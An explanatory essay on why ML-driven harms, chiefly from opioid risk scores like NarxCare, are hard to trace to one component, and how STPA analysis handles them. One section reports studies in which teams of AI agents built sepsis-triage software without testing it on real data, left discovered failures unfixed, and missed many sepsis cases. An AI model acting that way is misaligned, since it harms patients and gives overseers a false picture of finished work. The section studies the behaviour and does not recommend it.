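# Diffuse harms from machine learning systems: why they are hard to trace to one component, and how to analyse them

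## Losses, hazards and components: the ideas the analysis rests on

A machine learning (ML) system is software whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from rules that a person wrote. Hospitals and police forces use such systems to help decide how to treat people, and some of those decisions cause harm. This harm is often diffuse, meaning that it affects many people, in different places or over a long time, and no single case shows its size or cause. Safety engineers face a related problem when investigators find no broken part after an accident, and some researchers have begun to apply the engineers' methods to ML. One of the systems they have examined rates patients who take painkillers.

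### A high score and a refusal

In August 2022 Elizabeth Amirault, who had lived for years with chronic pain, was waiting at a hospital in Fort Wayne, Indiana, for a scan before a hip replacement. She told a nurse practitioner that she was in severe pain. As she recalled in KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, he answered that her Narx Score, which she had never heard of, was so high that he could not give her any narcotics.

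The number came from the records of a prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP), a state database of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. Both doctors and investigators use these databases. Ohio's helps prescribers avoid dangerous drug combinations, licensing boards investigate clinicians, and police pursue diversion (the passing of prescription drugs into illegal sale or use), according to the Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *2024-2025 Biennial Report*. Bamboo Health, a private company, sells NarxCare, software that turns the records into scores. More than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy retailers use it, according to the company's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*.

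A PDMP risk score rates a patient's risk of misusing or overdosing on drugs. NarxCare has two kinds, and Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) explains how both are calculated. For a Narx Score, the software counts a patient's prescribers, pharmacies, doses and overlapping prescriptions over several periods, and converts each count to a rank from 0 to 99 among the patients in the state's database. It then averages the ranks using fixed weights, with dose carrying half the total weight, and appends a digit for the number of active prescriptions. A sample patient with 15 prescribers in a year has a weighted average of 63 and two active narcotic prescriptions, so the score is 632. No part of this calculation is learned from data about outcomes, so the score that the nurse practitioner cited was not, strictly speaking, a product of machine learning.

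Bamboo Health built the Overdose Risk Score by fitting a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of an outcome from several inputs, to data on more than 5,000 deaths that autopsies had attributed to unintentional overdose and 500,000 patients who had not died that way. The score's nine inputs all come from the PDMP. They don't include a patient's history of overdose, mental illness or lung disease, though the company acknowledges that each may affect the risk.

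No part of the system clearly failed in Fort Wayne. Nothing suggests that the database held wrong records. The formula ranks a patient higher for having more prescribers, and Amirault suspected that "having a bunch of surgeries and different doctors" had counted against her. If she was right, the formula worked as its makers describe. They discuss a patient with 17 prescribers in a year and point out that a clinic with rotating staff could explain the number. The case against the nurse practitioner is stronger, because Bamboo Health warns repeatedly that nobody should refuse medication because of the scores alone. But Amirault's recollection is the only evidence of his reasons, and clinicians have reasons for caution that have nothing to do with the individual patient.

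Lesly Pompy, a pain specialist in Michigan, lost his licence after a 2016 raid over his prescribing patterns. A jury acquitted him of all charges in January 2023. He told KFF Health News that he believes data systems of this kind were involved. *Dosing Discrimination*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that risk scoring coerces clinicians into tapering or stopping patients' drugs, or abandoning the patients. Pharmacists also have licences to protect. Families lose income and care when a parent is in too much pain to work, and other patients find fewer doctors willing to take them on. Bamboo Health holds that the prescribing decision remains with the provider and that states decide who may see the data. Both points are fair, but they don't establish who should have prevented the refusal in Amirault's case.

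One objection is that this search for a faulty part stopped too soon, because the scores could be inaccurate. In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the overdose model from its published inputs, using California's PDMP records and a national set of insurance claims. The rebuilt model's precision, the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, was between 0.01 and 0.32, whereas Bamboo Health reports 0.75. The comparison is loose because they had no overdose deaths to train on and used substitutes such as the start of addiction treatment. They suspect that the original model uses undisclosed inputs or processing steps.

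A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that precision depends on how rare overdose deaths are. Bamboo Health reports that the model flags 57% of the people who died and correctly clears 81% of those who did not. Those rates give a precision of 75% only when the two groups are equally large: 57 / (57 + 19) = 0.75. The training data held about 100 survivors for each death. At that ratio, a model that exactly matches the published error rates flags 57 of every 100 people who die and 1,900 of the 10,000 who do not. Its precision is about 3%, meaning that about 97% of the people it flags do not die of an overdose.

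### The 2023 study

In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023) at the Naval Postgraduate School tested whether System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method engineers use on spacecraft and nuclear plants, could identify social and ethical risks in ML. They applied it to a notional prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP) score, modelled on those used in most states, and to a facial recognition system that police use to find suspects. They had no access to a working PDMP scoring system or to the police version of the facial recognition system, so they reconstructed both from manuals, patents, testimony and similar documents.

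In both cases the team had to deal with losses that spread across many kinds of stakeholder (anyone with something to lose) and were hard to localise, or trace to one misbehaving component. Their facial recognition example shows how scale alone can cause such losses. A system that is right 99.9% of the time would get an excellent test result, but if it were applied once to each of New York City's 5.4 million adults, it would misidentify 5,400 people, each of whom would have a grievance.

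In the PDMP case, Jatho and colleagues treated drug diversion as the score's target. In documentation issued seven months later, Bamboo Health stated that it trained the Overdose Risk Score to predict overdose death, so this detail needs correcting before anyone applies the case to NarxCare.

### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from the STPA handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018), and using them loosely quickly leads to errors in the analysis.

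| Term | Meaning | Example from the PDMP case |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Damage to something a stakeholder values | A patient's severe pain goes untreated |
| Component | One part of a system: a dataset, a model, a user interface, a person in a role or an organisation | The dispensing database; the pharmacist |
| System boundary | The line around what the analysts treat as open to control; the rest is environment | Scores, clinics and state rules lie inside; the street supply of fentanyl lies outside |
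| Hazard | A state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions | A patient who needs an opioid has no prescriber willing to provide it |
| Controller and controlled process | A person, organisation or machine that constrains something, and the thing it constrains | A prescriber, and the patient's treatment |
| Control action | What a controller does to the process below it | Prescribing, tapering or refusing an opioid |
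| Feedback | The information that comes back | The patient's account of the pain; the PDMP record |
| Unsafe control action | A control action that leads to a hazard in a given context because it is given, withheld, mistimed, too large or too small | The prescriber withholds an opioid from a patient in severe pain whose overdose risk is low |
| Loss scenario | A causal account of how an unsafe control action or another path leads to a loss | A series of operations raises a score, and a clinician misreads it (told in full below) |

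Of these ideas, hazards are the hardest to apply. Leveson and Thomas separate them from losses because a loss usually depends on things that nobody in the system controls. The operators of a nuclear plant can prevent a release of radioactive material, but they cannot control the wind that would carry it. Similarly, whether a refused patient dies may depend on what a street dealer put in a pill, but the clinics and the state can do something about patients having nowhere else to go. A hazard should also describe the whole system rather than a faulty component. Jatho and colleagues do not strictly follow this rule when they list biased data as a hazard.

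A description of an unsafe control action must include the context that makes it unsafe. Refusing an opioid can be the right decision for a patient who already takes sedatives, so analysts have to specify when it is the wrong one. Control doesn't guarantee obedience. A licensing board, for example, controls prescribers even though some of them ignore it. Analysts can disagree about which arrows in the diagram are control and which are feedback. Jatho and colleagues treat the risk score as a control action on patient care, though it could as easily be called feedback to the prescriber. Leveson and Thomas think such choices rarely matter much, because a problem that analysts miss under one label turns up later under the other.

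A loss scenario joins these pieces into a sequence of events that somebody could check. Suppose a patient has three operations in a year under three surgeons, and each surgeon writes a short opioid prescription. The rising count of prescribers raises the patient's score. A clinician who has never met the patient sees the score beside the vital signs, reads it as a sign of drug-seeking, and refuses to prescribe. The patient's pain goes untreated. No one tells the clinician what happened afterwards, so the clinician also refuses the next patient with that score.

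### Two views of safety

The older approach to safety would look for the component that failed in this story. Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) examines how each component can fail and what the effects would be. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Both assume that fewer or milder failures make a system safer, which is roughly true for much electromechanical equipment.

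According to Leveson and Thomas, it holds when components act independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and have no feedback loops between them. PDMP scoring violates the last condition. A patient whose doctor stops prescribing looks for another doctor, and once the new one prescribes, this raises the count that may have alarmed the first doctor.

The sociologist Charles Perrow attacked the older view in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that in complex systems with tightly coupled parts, several small failures will eventually combine in a way no one foresaw, and that the backups engineers add for safety can contribute. Perrow's accidents still begin with something failing, but Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, does not require a failure. She treats safety as a property of the whole system and argues that an accident can happen when components interact badly, even if each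 does what its designers asked.

Her handbook with Thomas gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The spacecraft was meant to slow its descent with engines and shut them down as soon as sensors on its legs detected touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but it was not in the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. The software engineers had set it to start early to even out the load on the processor. The software mistook the false signals for a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

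The requirements can reasonably be said to have failed here, but saying so concedes most of the argument. The missing requirement concerned a relation between the legs, the sensors and the software's start time, and an engineer who checked each of them against its own specification would have passed all three. Leveson and Thomas go further and state that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the older methods found, and more. They promote the method and cite presentations at their own workshops as evidence, so this claim deserves less weight than the example.

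### Four steps, and what machine learning changes

STPA turns the second view into a procedure. The analysts first define the losses, the hazards and the system boundary. Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. Then they identify the contexts in which each control action would be unsafe. Last, they write loss scenarios to explain why an unsafe action might happen, or why a safe one might not be carried out properly. They return to earlier steps whenever a later one turns up something new.

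This analysis is easier when somebody has written down what the parts should do. The lander's engineers could reread their requirements and find the gap. Jatho and colleagues point out that an ML model has no such written requirements, because its behaviour is induced by decisions about data and modelling.

Buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, is an example. It is itself an opioid, and several inputs to the Overdose Risk Score count it towards the patient's total dose. In the training data, which covered 2013 to 2016, 7% of the people who died had been on medication for addiction, compared with 23% in a later set of deaths from another state, covering 2017 to 2023. Taking the treatment can now raise a patient's score considerably, and Bamboo Health advises clinicians to take this into account. In the training data, patients who scored between 600 and 699 had 19 times the odds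 of overdose death of those who scored under 200. In the later data, the figure for everyone at 600 or above was 4.4, though it is based on only 13 deaths. The company also cites the spread of illicit opioids, which no PDMP records.

The model stayed the same throughout. The published documentation does not say what score a patient on buprenorphine should get, so it cannot be used to check whether the model departed from its specification. The company's descriptions of the score's purpose also differ. The 2023 overview presents the score as an indicator of the likelihood of an overdose death, while the Frequently Asked Questions state that it does not predict one.

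Jatho and colleagues spent considerable time moving between levels of detail for this reason. They came to see the effort as useful, because to draw the control structure they had to write down what the system was supposed to do, which gave them an "ersatz" specification. They also included the development team in the diagram as a controller, with the choice of data, features and training target as its control actions. Counting buprenorphine towards the opioid dose is then one of the team's control actions, and analysts can ask in which contexts it leads to a hazard, as they would for a refused prescription.

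## Why losses spread and no single part explains them

### A target that stands in for the goal

The choice of training target has wider consequences than any of the development team's other control actions, because every later part of the system serves that target. In the PDMP case, Jatho and colleagues found a mismatch between the target and the states' goal. The states wanted less addiction and fewer overdoses, but the score, as the researchers understood it, was designed to minimise drug diversion. Such a target is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal.

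Diversion leaves traces in pharmacy records that software can count, such as a long list of prescribers. Clinicians cut prescriptions for patients whose records show these traces. Diversion drops, so the program looks successful whether or not fewer people die. The losses fall on patients whose records resemble diversion for some other reason, and on those who replace a lost prescription with something more dangerous. A more accurate model wouldn't help the second group, because it would only be better at finding diversion.

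The Overdose Risk Score doesn't fit this account well, because Bamboo Health trained it on overdose deaths. Jatho and colleagues note that state manuals call key variables "predictive of unintentional overdose death". According to *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, NarxCare's models are meant to predict adverse opioid-related outcomes. The Narx Scores fit better, because they count the traces directly.

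Changing the target to overdose deaths only partly closes the gap. A clinician needs to know whether refusing this patient would make addiction or an overdose less likely, which can't be learned from a prediction of who will come to harm. Angela Kilby, an economist at Northeastern University, built a model that imitates the Overdose Risk Score. In WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021), she reports "no correlation whatsoever" between a patient's chance of a high-risk label and the fall in that patient's risk of opioid use disorder (addiction). Swedish data in *Risk factors for the development of opioid use disorder* suggest one reason, which is that some characteristics make people more likely both to receive an opioid and to become addicted. Part of the risk that a score detects would therefore exist without the prescription.

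National trends also fit badly with the assumption that fewer prescriptions mean fewer deaths. WIRED reports that the amount of opioids US doctors prescribed fell by 60% between 2011 and 2020, while the overdose death rate at least doubled. Jatho and colleagues conclude from similar figures that reducing diversion may cost lives. Two national trends can't establish that, because illegally made fentanyl spread in the same years.

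An analyst can recognise a proxy gap by writing down the goal and the quantity the system optimises, then asking who measures each. In 2021 a data science manager at Appriss, which then owned NarxCare, presented figures showing that the software had sped up the decline in opioid prescribing in six states by about 10%. When asked how the software had affected patients' lives, the manager said the company was looking for data.

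### Rare outcomes in large populations

Even with a perfect target, a model would make errors, and when the outcome is rare, most of its flags are wrong, as the Overdose Risk Score's published error rates implied. Jatho and colleagues cite Kilby's finding that only 11% of the patients in the top 1% of scores were true cases, and that those cases made up 37% of the total. In a population of a million, a model that flags the top 1% would flag 10,000 people, 1,100 correctly and 8,900 wrongly. Those 1,100 are 37% of about 2,970 cases, so the model would miss about 1,870.

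WIRED's account of the study confirms the 11% but doesn't mention the 37%. Together, the two figures imply that 0.30% of people are cases. That is close to the rate in Kilby's data, which held some 23,000 cases among roughly 7 million people, or 0.33%. However, she excluded from training the 56% of cases whose addiction came before their first prescription. The data are old, covering people with employer insurance between 2005 and 2012, and the outcome was a diagnosis of opioid use disorder, not an overdose death. Kilby worked from insurance claims and had no PDMP records.

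Newer models have the same difficulty. *Developing and Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm*, published in March 2026, describes a research model for predicting opioid use disorder, which is not a PDMP score. When the researchers applied it to patients of a Pittsburgh health system, 8.15% of the top 1% developed the disorder, against 0.58% of patients overall. That is a 14-fold difference, and a respectable result by the usual standards of the field. Converted to counts per million people, it looks like this beside Kilby's results:

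| Model and cutoff | Flagged | Correctly | Wrongly | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilby, top 1% | 10,000 | 1,100 | 8,900 | 1,870 |
| Kilby, top 5% | 50,000 | Under 2,500 | Over 47,500 | Not reported |
| 2026 model in Pittsburgh, top 1% | 10,000 | 815 | 9,185 | 4,985 |

Hospitals also use a commercial score from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software. Anson's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’* describes an evaluation of the score on more than 700,000 patients. Of the 2,362 who had an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder, the score had marked 185 as high risk. Its success rate with low-risk patients was 99.7%, but labelling every patient low risk would have been right about as often, because only about 0.34% of the patients had either outcome. The rebuilt NarxCare models of Wang and colleagues, with a precision of 0.32 at best, fit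 the same pattern.

Let p be the share of people who will have the outcome and f the share of everyone else whom the model flags. Even if the model catches every true case, wrong flags outnumber right ones whenever f(1 − p) is greater than p. For example, if p is 0.3%, a model that flags only one in 200 of the people who won't have the outcome still produces more wrong flags than right ones.

Nobody working in a single clinic sees these totals. In a practice with 2,000 patients, Kilby's top-1% cutoff would flag about 20 people, 2 of them correctly, and miss about 4 cases. The clinicians can't easily learn which flags are correct. A patient who loses a prescription and never becomes addicted looks like a success, but most such patients would not have become addicted anyway. Before deployment, an analyst therefore has to multiply the error rates by the number of people who will be scored, because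 complaints afterwards will arrive one at a time.

### Prescribers who protect themselves

These counts leave out how clinicians react to the score. Clinicians do not simply follow it, because regulators judge them by the same records. Jatho and colleagues describe how the combined scores of a doctor's patients put pressure on decisions about each patient, even when the total has nothing to do with that patient. They connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

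Oliva's *Dosing Discrimination* describes a hypothetical case in which a retired soldier finds a civilian doctor who continues an existing opioid prescription. Some months later, the doctor comes under federal investigation because of her prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP) data and stops the drug. Other prescribers refuse to take over, each with a different excuse, and the patient goes into withdrawal. Each doctor reduced a real professional risk by stopping the drug or refusing to prescribe it.

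Each refusal also makes the next more likely. Suppose ten doctors share 100 high-scoring patients equally. If four doctors stop accepting them, the other six have about 17 each, and their own figures look worse. If two more then stop, the remaining four have 25 each. The starting point is realistic, since WIRED cites research in which 43% of US clinics refused new patients who needed opioids. The patients who lose out are often the sickest, because seriously ill people see more specialists. WIRED also reports an estimate that a fifth of the patients most likely to look like doctor-shoppers have cancer.

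The effect on patients is harder to establish. WIRED reports that stopping a long-term prescription without offering effective alternative care is associated with nearly three times the risk of overdose death. But doctors may stop prescriptions for the patients who already worry them most, so we can't attribute the whole difference to stopping. Drug Policy Facts' *Clinical Decision Support Tools and Pain Management* describes a move to the illicit market only as a potential result of abrupt cuts.

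Kilby's earlier work, the 2016 MIT thesis *The economics of pain management*, gives better evidence of some other losses. She studied patients who lose access to opioids after a state introduces a monitoring program. Her insurance claims came from 38 states that had introduced programs at different times, which makes it easier to separate the programs' effects from national trends. Kilby expected less prescribing to improve health and productivity but, according to WIRED, found higher medical spending, more pain among hospital patients and more missed workdays. These losses are spread among insurers, hospitals and employers, and none of them appears in a PDMP.

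This mechanism is likely wherever the people who act on a score also have something to fear from it. Another sign is a change in their behaviour soon after someone starts measuring them. Some adaptations are probably helpful. For example, Appriss has pointed to an increase in buprenorphine prescriptions in areas that use NarxCare.

### Fair parts in an unfair system

If one clinic turns a patient away, the patient can try another, so what matters to the patient is whether any clinic accepts them. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) examines what happens to fairness when decisions combine in this way.

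Suppose two groups of patients have equal need. In the first group, every patient has a 75% chance of acceptance at any clinic. In the second, half the patients are certain to be accepted at any clinic and the other half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. An auditor who compares the groups' acceptance rates at one clinic finds no difference. But if every patient applies to two clinics that decide independently, both clinics reject 6.25% of the first group (0.25²) and 12.5% of the second (0.5 × 0.5²).

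Everyone is at least as well off with two clinics as with one, and the gap between the most and least fortunate patients shrinks from 50 percentage points to 25. Dwork and Ilvento take the example partly as evidence that comparing group averages is an unreliable test. It does prove that equal rates at each clinic don't guarantee equal rates overall.

Dwork and Ilvento's case of two advertisers competing for one space is more troubling. Two people are equally qualified for a job, and the employer's software bids to show each of them its advertisement 80% of the time. A seller of household goods bids for the first person 60% of the time and the second 10% of the time, which is reasonable if the first is likelier to buy. The seller pays more, so it wins whenever both bid. The first person therefore sees the job advertisement with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%, and the second with probability 0.9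 × 0.8 = 72%. These percentages are illustrative, but Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two tasks on which people differ, there are classifiers that are fair separately but unfair in competition, whatever rule breaks the ties.

An obvious repair can hide the problem. If the employer notices that too few women see the advertisement and bids more for women in general, it will reach more women without children, but the seller will still outbid it for new mothers. The rates for men and women may now match while mothers remain excluded, and the law may bar the employer from collecting the data that would reveal this. Dwork and Ilvento also show that parts that look unfair can form a fair system, so neither passing nor failing a component test shows whether the whole system is fair. It is a warning sign when a person's outcome depends on several decisions and nobody has calculated the combined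 rate.

### One vendor and many refusals

The calculation for two clinics assumed that the second decides independently of the first. If both follow the same score, the second refuses everyone the first refused. A patient with a 50% chance of refusal at each of six clinics has a 1.6% chance of being refused by all six if the clinics decide independently, but a 50% chance if they share one model.

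Ryan Ward, an advocate for people in recovery in Florida, had something like this happen in 2018. His usual pharmacy had stopped carrying buprenorphine, and he could not fill his prescription at a Walmart, two branches of CVS or three of Walgreens. A pharmacist at a seventh shop looked him up and found a very high Overdose Risk Score. She used her own judgement and filled the prescription, reasoning that it made no sense to withhold a drug that prevents overdoses in order to prevent one. WIRED's account doesn't give the other pharmacists' reasons, so we can only infer, though strongly, that the score played a part in all six refusals.

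Estimates of NarxCare's reach differ, perhaps because some count states that license the scores and others count any use of the vendor's software. The company reports more than 20 states. According to *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024*, 52 of 54 US monitoring programs have adopted NarxCare. *Are Treatment Services Ready for the Use of Big Data Analytics* reports that it is in medical record systems in over 45 states and could influence a billion clinical encounters a year. By any of these estimates, a patient with a misleading score has few places to seek care where nobody will see it.

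Experiments with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, isolate the effect of a shared input. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents choosing between services with limited capacity. In some groups all nine agents received the same random number, while in others each agent received a different one, and both conditions used the same set of numbers overall. For two of the models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions but the groups' results differed markedly, so testing agents one at a time would not have revealed the effect.

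People vary more than AI agents do. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared traffic warning led the agents to keep avoiding a road that would have been quicker. Of the 240 human participants, 129 had average journeys of under 60 minutes, but no agent did. The researchers think people's differing habits may have spread them across the roads, but the study's design can't confirm this.

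An analyst can look for this mechanism by comparing the number of repeated refusals with the number that independent decisions would produce. If six pharmacies each refuse 10% of patients independently, only one patient in a million should be refused by all six. A much higher rate suggests that the refusals have a common cause. That cause could be a faulty score, or it could be a truly dangerous combination of drugs that all six pharmacies are right to refuse. A comparison with pharmacies that don't see the score helps to distinguish the two.

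### Teams of AI agents

When agents work together, losses can also arise because each agent leaves a problem to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that could not message one another.

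The instructions asked for software that would catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It was impossible to do both. The test set had 28 sepsis patients out of 100, so the software had to catch at least 27, and treating them at $4,000 each would bring the average cost across all 100 patients to at least $1,080. The agents had to choose which goal to miss, and teams caught fewer sepsis cases than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

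Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Teams ran the finished software on real data less often than single agents did, so they less often discovered that it was missing patients. When an agent on a team did discover the problem, the team was less likely to try to fix it. Averaged across models, single agents did 24 points better than teams, but the advantage fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and repair. Statistically, these behaviours explain 84% of the gap. That figure may be too high because the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, though it had to support every label with a quotation.

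The researchers also changed the teams, which provides stronger evidence. Giving one coder responsibility for the safety of the whole system, with permission to alter anyone's files, improved the result by 26 points on average. Adding a safety document from the manager raised the gain to 32 points and was the only change that reliably restored single-agent results on the sepsis task, which group chats and mutual review failed to do. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview went from having the largest gap to the smallest, at 3 points compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap in the news task for only one model, so the mechanism is much less certain outside the sepsis task.

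Those agents all worked for the same client. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each user a separate agent and made the users share something scarce. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, they compared these teams with one coordinator acting for everybody. The results for three settings, using Claude Opus 5 and letting the team's agents communicate, were:

| Shared resource | Measure | One coordinator | One agent per user |
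|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for a software release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

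Agents in larger teams were often less likely to act. In the computing setting, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to a quarter. Missing information did not always explain the failures. In the clinic scenarios where facts about a patient arrived over several calls, at least one Opus 5 agent eventually had every relevant fact in 80% of the cases where no agent booked the patient in time. Many agents found a later appointment instead of displacing a routine one that day.

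In both studies, an agent could do its own assignment acceptably while the group did badly. Before relying on such a team, an analyst should ask whether any agent runs the complete system on real cases and is allowed to change other agents' work. If none does, passing tests of individual agents are weak evidence that the team will do well.

### Losses that do come from one part

Some harms have a more ordinary explanation. In July 2020 a hospital in Michigan stopped giving opioids to Kathryn, a psychology student with severe pain from endometriosis, after a member of staff saw her NarxCare scores. Her gynaecologist then stopped treating her, citing NarxCare. According to WIRED, the likely cause was medication for her two sick dogs. Vets had prescribed them opioids, benzodiazepines and barbiturates, and an animal's prescriptions go under the owner's name. Appriss says that pets very rarely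 raise a score. Still, a tester could find the fault by adding a dog's prescriptions to an otherwise ordinary record and recalculating the score, without studying any clinics.

The Opioid Risk Tool, a questionnaire from 2005, had a similarly local defect. It counted a history of sexual abuse as a risk factor only for female patients, because its designer, Lynn Webster, had found a study of girls and none of boys. Entering the same answers for a man and a woman reveals the difference. An updated version has removed it, but some medical record systems still seem to contain older versions, so a local defect can still have widespread effects.

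An analyst can check whether a loss comes from one part by testing that part alone on inputs with known correct answers, then repairing only that part and rerunning the whole system. If the part fails the test and repairing it removes most of the loss, the analyst can reasonably stop looking for other causes. Dividing a loss among several causes takes more work.

The group orders in Paliskara and colleagues' study come close to meeting both conditions. Agents often placed an order before reading a message that contained another user's request. The researchers added a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, then reran the Opus 5 cases that had failed. The request was preserved in 73% of them. Rerunning the cases without the check preserved it in 46%, so a before-and-after comparison alone would have credited the check with many recoveries that were due to chance.

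A successful repair doesn't prove that the part was faulty. In the software release setting, the same researchers told every agent the release manager's priorities and had a lead agent drop the least important change. The Opus 5 teams' score rose from 81% to 97%, though no agent had malfunctioned before. The agents lacked a shared order of priorities, which no test of a single agent would have revealed.

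The mix-up with the dogs' prescriptions may or may not explain Kathryn's high score. She also took a benzodiazepine for post-traumatic stress disorder, and combining benzodiazepines with opioids is a known overdose risk. Recalculating her score without the dogs' prescriptions would show how much they raised it. If it stayed high, correcting the record would still leave her without a doctor to treat her pain.

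## Listing who can lose, and what

Kathryn's pain would have gone untreated whether she lost her doctor because of her dogs' prescriptions, her own medication or her gynaecologist's caution. Analysts using STPA therefore identify the losses before looking for their causes. They name the stakeholders, ask what each one values, write down each possible loss, and merge the entries that overlap.

The easiest stakeholders to name are the users of a PDMP score, the prescribers and pharmacists who see it on their screens. The score rates patients, some of whom, like Elizabeth Amirault, have never heard of it. Bystanders, who may have no contact with the score, include a patient's children and people who can't find a doctor because local practices have stopped taking patients with pain. Hospitals, licensing boards and the vendor have money, authority or reputations at stake. Groups need their own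 entries, because poor patients could receive worse care on average without any one of them being able to prove it.

Asking what people value brings up losses other than injury. A patient wants relief from pain, but probably also wants privacy and a doctor who believes them. A pharmacist wants to help customers and keep their own licence.

Each entry should state who loses what, but not why. "A biased score denies a patient treatment" is a poor entry because analysts who start from it will look for bias and may stop if they find none. "A patient's severe pain goes untreated" lets them consider other causes too, such as a misleading score, a frightened pharmacist or a drug shortage. Causes are easily mistaken for losses. Jatho and colleagues list abandonment as both a loss and a hazard, but abandonment is something a doctor does, and the patient loses care as a result. They also list the "herding"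 of desperate patients towards illegal drugs, which can lead to several losses, including prison, addiction and death.

### Thirty losses reduced to five

The team's first list for the PDMP score had over thirty possible losses under 15 headings. Some overlapped, with two headings for inequity between social groups and at least three for reduced access to care. Others were very specific. For example, the team asked whether an employer could consider an applicant's score when filling a job that involves dispensing drugs, and whether the score could feed into credit or hiring software.

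Thirty losses are too many to carry through an analysis in which every hazard has to lead to at least one of them. The team merged them into five categories:

| Category | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1. Death, injury or disability | Patient death; untreated conditions, including pain; further physical or mental injury |
| 2. Disparity of benefit or harm | Differences between groups in what they receive, how the system represents them and how well it serves them |
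| 3. Social or economic injury | Damage to reputation, occupation or family; privacy violations |
| 4. Damage to the quality of healthcare | Abandonment; loss of autonomy in clinical judgement; reduced access to doctors |
| 5. Coerced criminality or unsafe treatment | Herding towards unsafe or illicit behaviour; more scrutiny from law enforcement |

A quick way to test a merged list is to check it for each item in the original. Patient death, untreated pain and privacy violations are all there. Doctors' and pharmacists' licences and the cost of their liability insurance are missing. Both could fit under "occupational damage", but the original list used that phrase under untreated pain to refer to the patient's job, and a reader who has only the five new categories will probably understand it that way. The original also named survivors of sexual assault, people with a prior arrest, and poor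 people, who might score higher because the method of payment counts. The new list keeps three kinds of disparity but doesn't name the groups who suffer them.

These omissions can lead to the wrong remedy. If the list leaves out the doctor's licence, a refusal to treat a high-scoring patient looks like a misunderstanding of the score. Training the doctor to read the score properly then seems the obvious remedy, but the doctor would still have a licence to protect. Jatho and colleagues avoided this mistake, since their findings include the pressure on prescribers. Someone who later works from the five categories alone is more likely to make it.

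Merging is still worth doing, provided that the analysts record who bears each loss. A table with a row for each stakeholder does this without lengthening the list of categories:

| Stakeholder | 1. Death, injury | 2. Disparity | 3. Social, economic | 4. Healthcare | 5. Crime, unsafe treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with a score | Untreated pain; overdose | – | Job; privacy | A doctor | Illicit drugs; arrest |
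| Patient's children | – | – | Household income; a parent's care | – | A parent in prison |
| Prescriber | – | – | Licence; insurance costs | Freedom of clinical judgement | Investigation |
| Pharmacist | – | – | Licence; insurance costs | Freedom of professional judgement | Investigation |
| Other people in pain | Untreated pain | – | – | Doctors willing to take them | – |
| Poor patients, as a group | – | Care equal to that of richer patients with the same need | – | – | – |

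A dash means only that nobody has thought of a loss yet. Such a table also makes gaps easier to notice. This one has no row for the state, the vendor or hospitals, which a reader who works for one of them would see immediately.

### Losses that belong to the public

The disparity column has a single entry because a disparity is a comparison between groups, which one patient's treatment cannot show. Some other losses also exist only at the group level. When Jatho and colleagues analysed police facial recognition, they separated the losses that individuals experience from those they could describe only for society as a whole, and found the two shorter lists easier to work with than one long one.

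The individual losses include physical harm, harassment, lost time and money, and a job or university place missed because of a wrongful arrest. The societal losses are justice, public resources, opportunities for a whole population, and privacy. Confidence in the justice system and freedom from surveillance can be listed as both individual and societal losses without double counting.

Suppose the police wrongly arrest a man because software matched his face to a photograph. He may never trust the courts again, but the courts will work much as before. If most of his neighbourhood stops trusting them, witnesses may stop coming forward, and crimes against people no camera ever recorded may go unsolved. One way to separate the individual loss from the shared one is to imagine that the state compensates everyone it wrongly arrested. Compensation would partly repair the individual losses, but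 neighbours who were never arrested, and so received nothing, might still refuse to testify.

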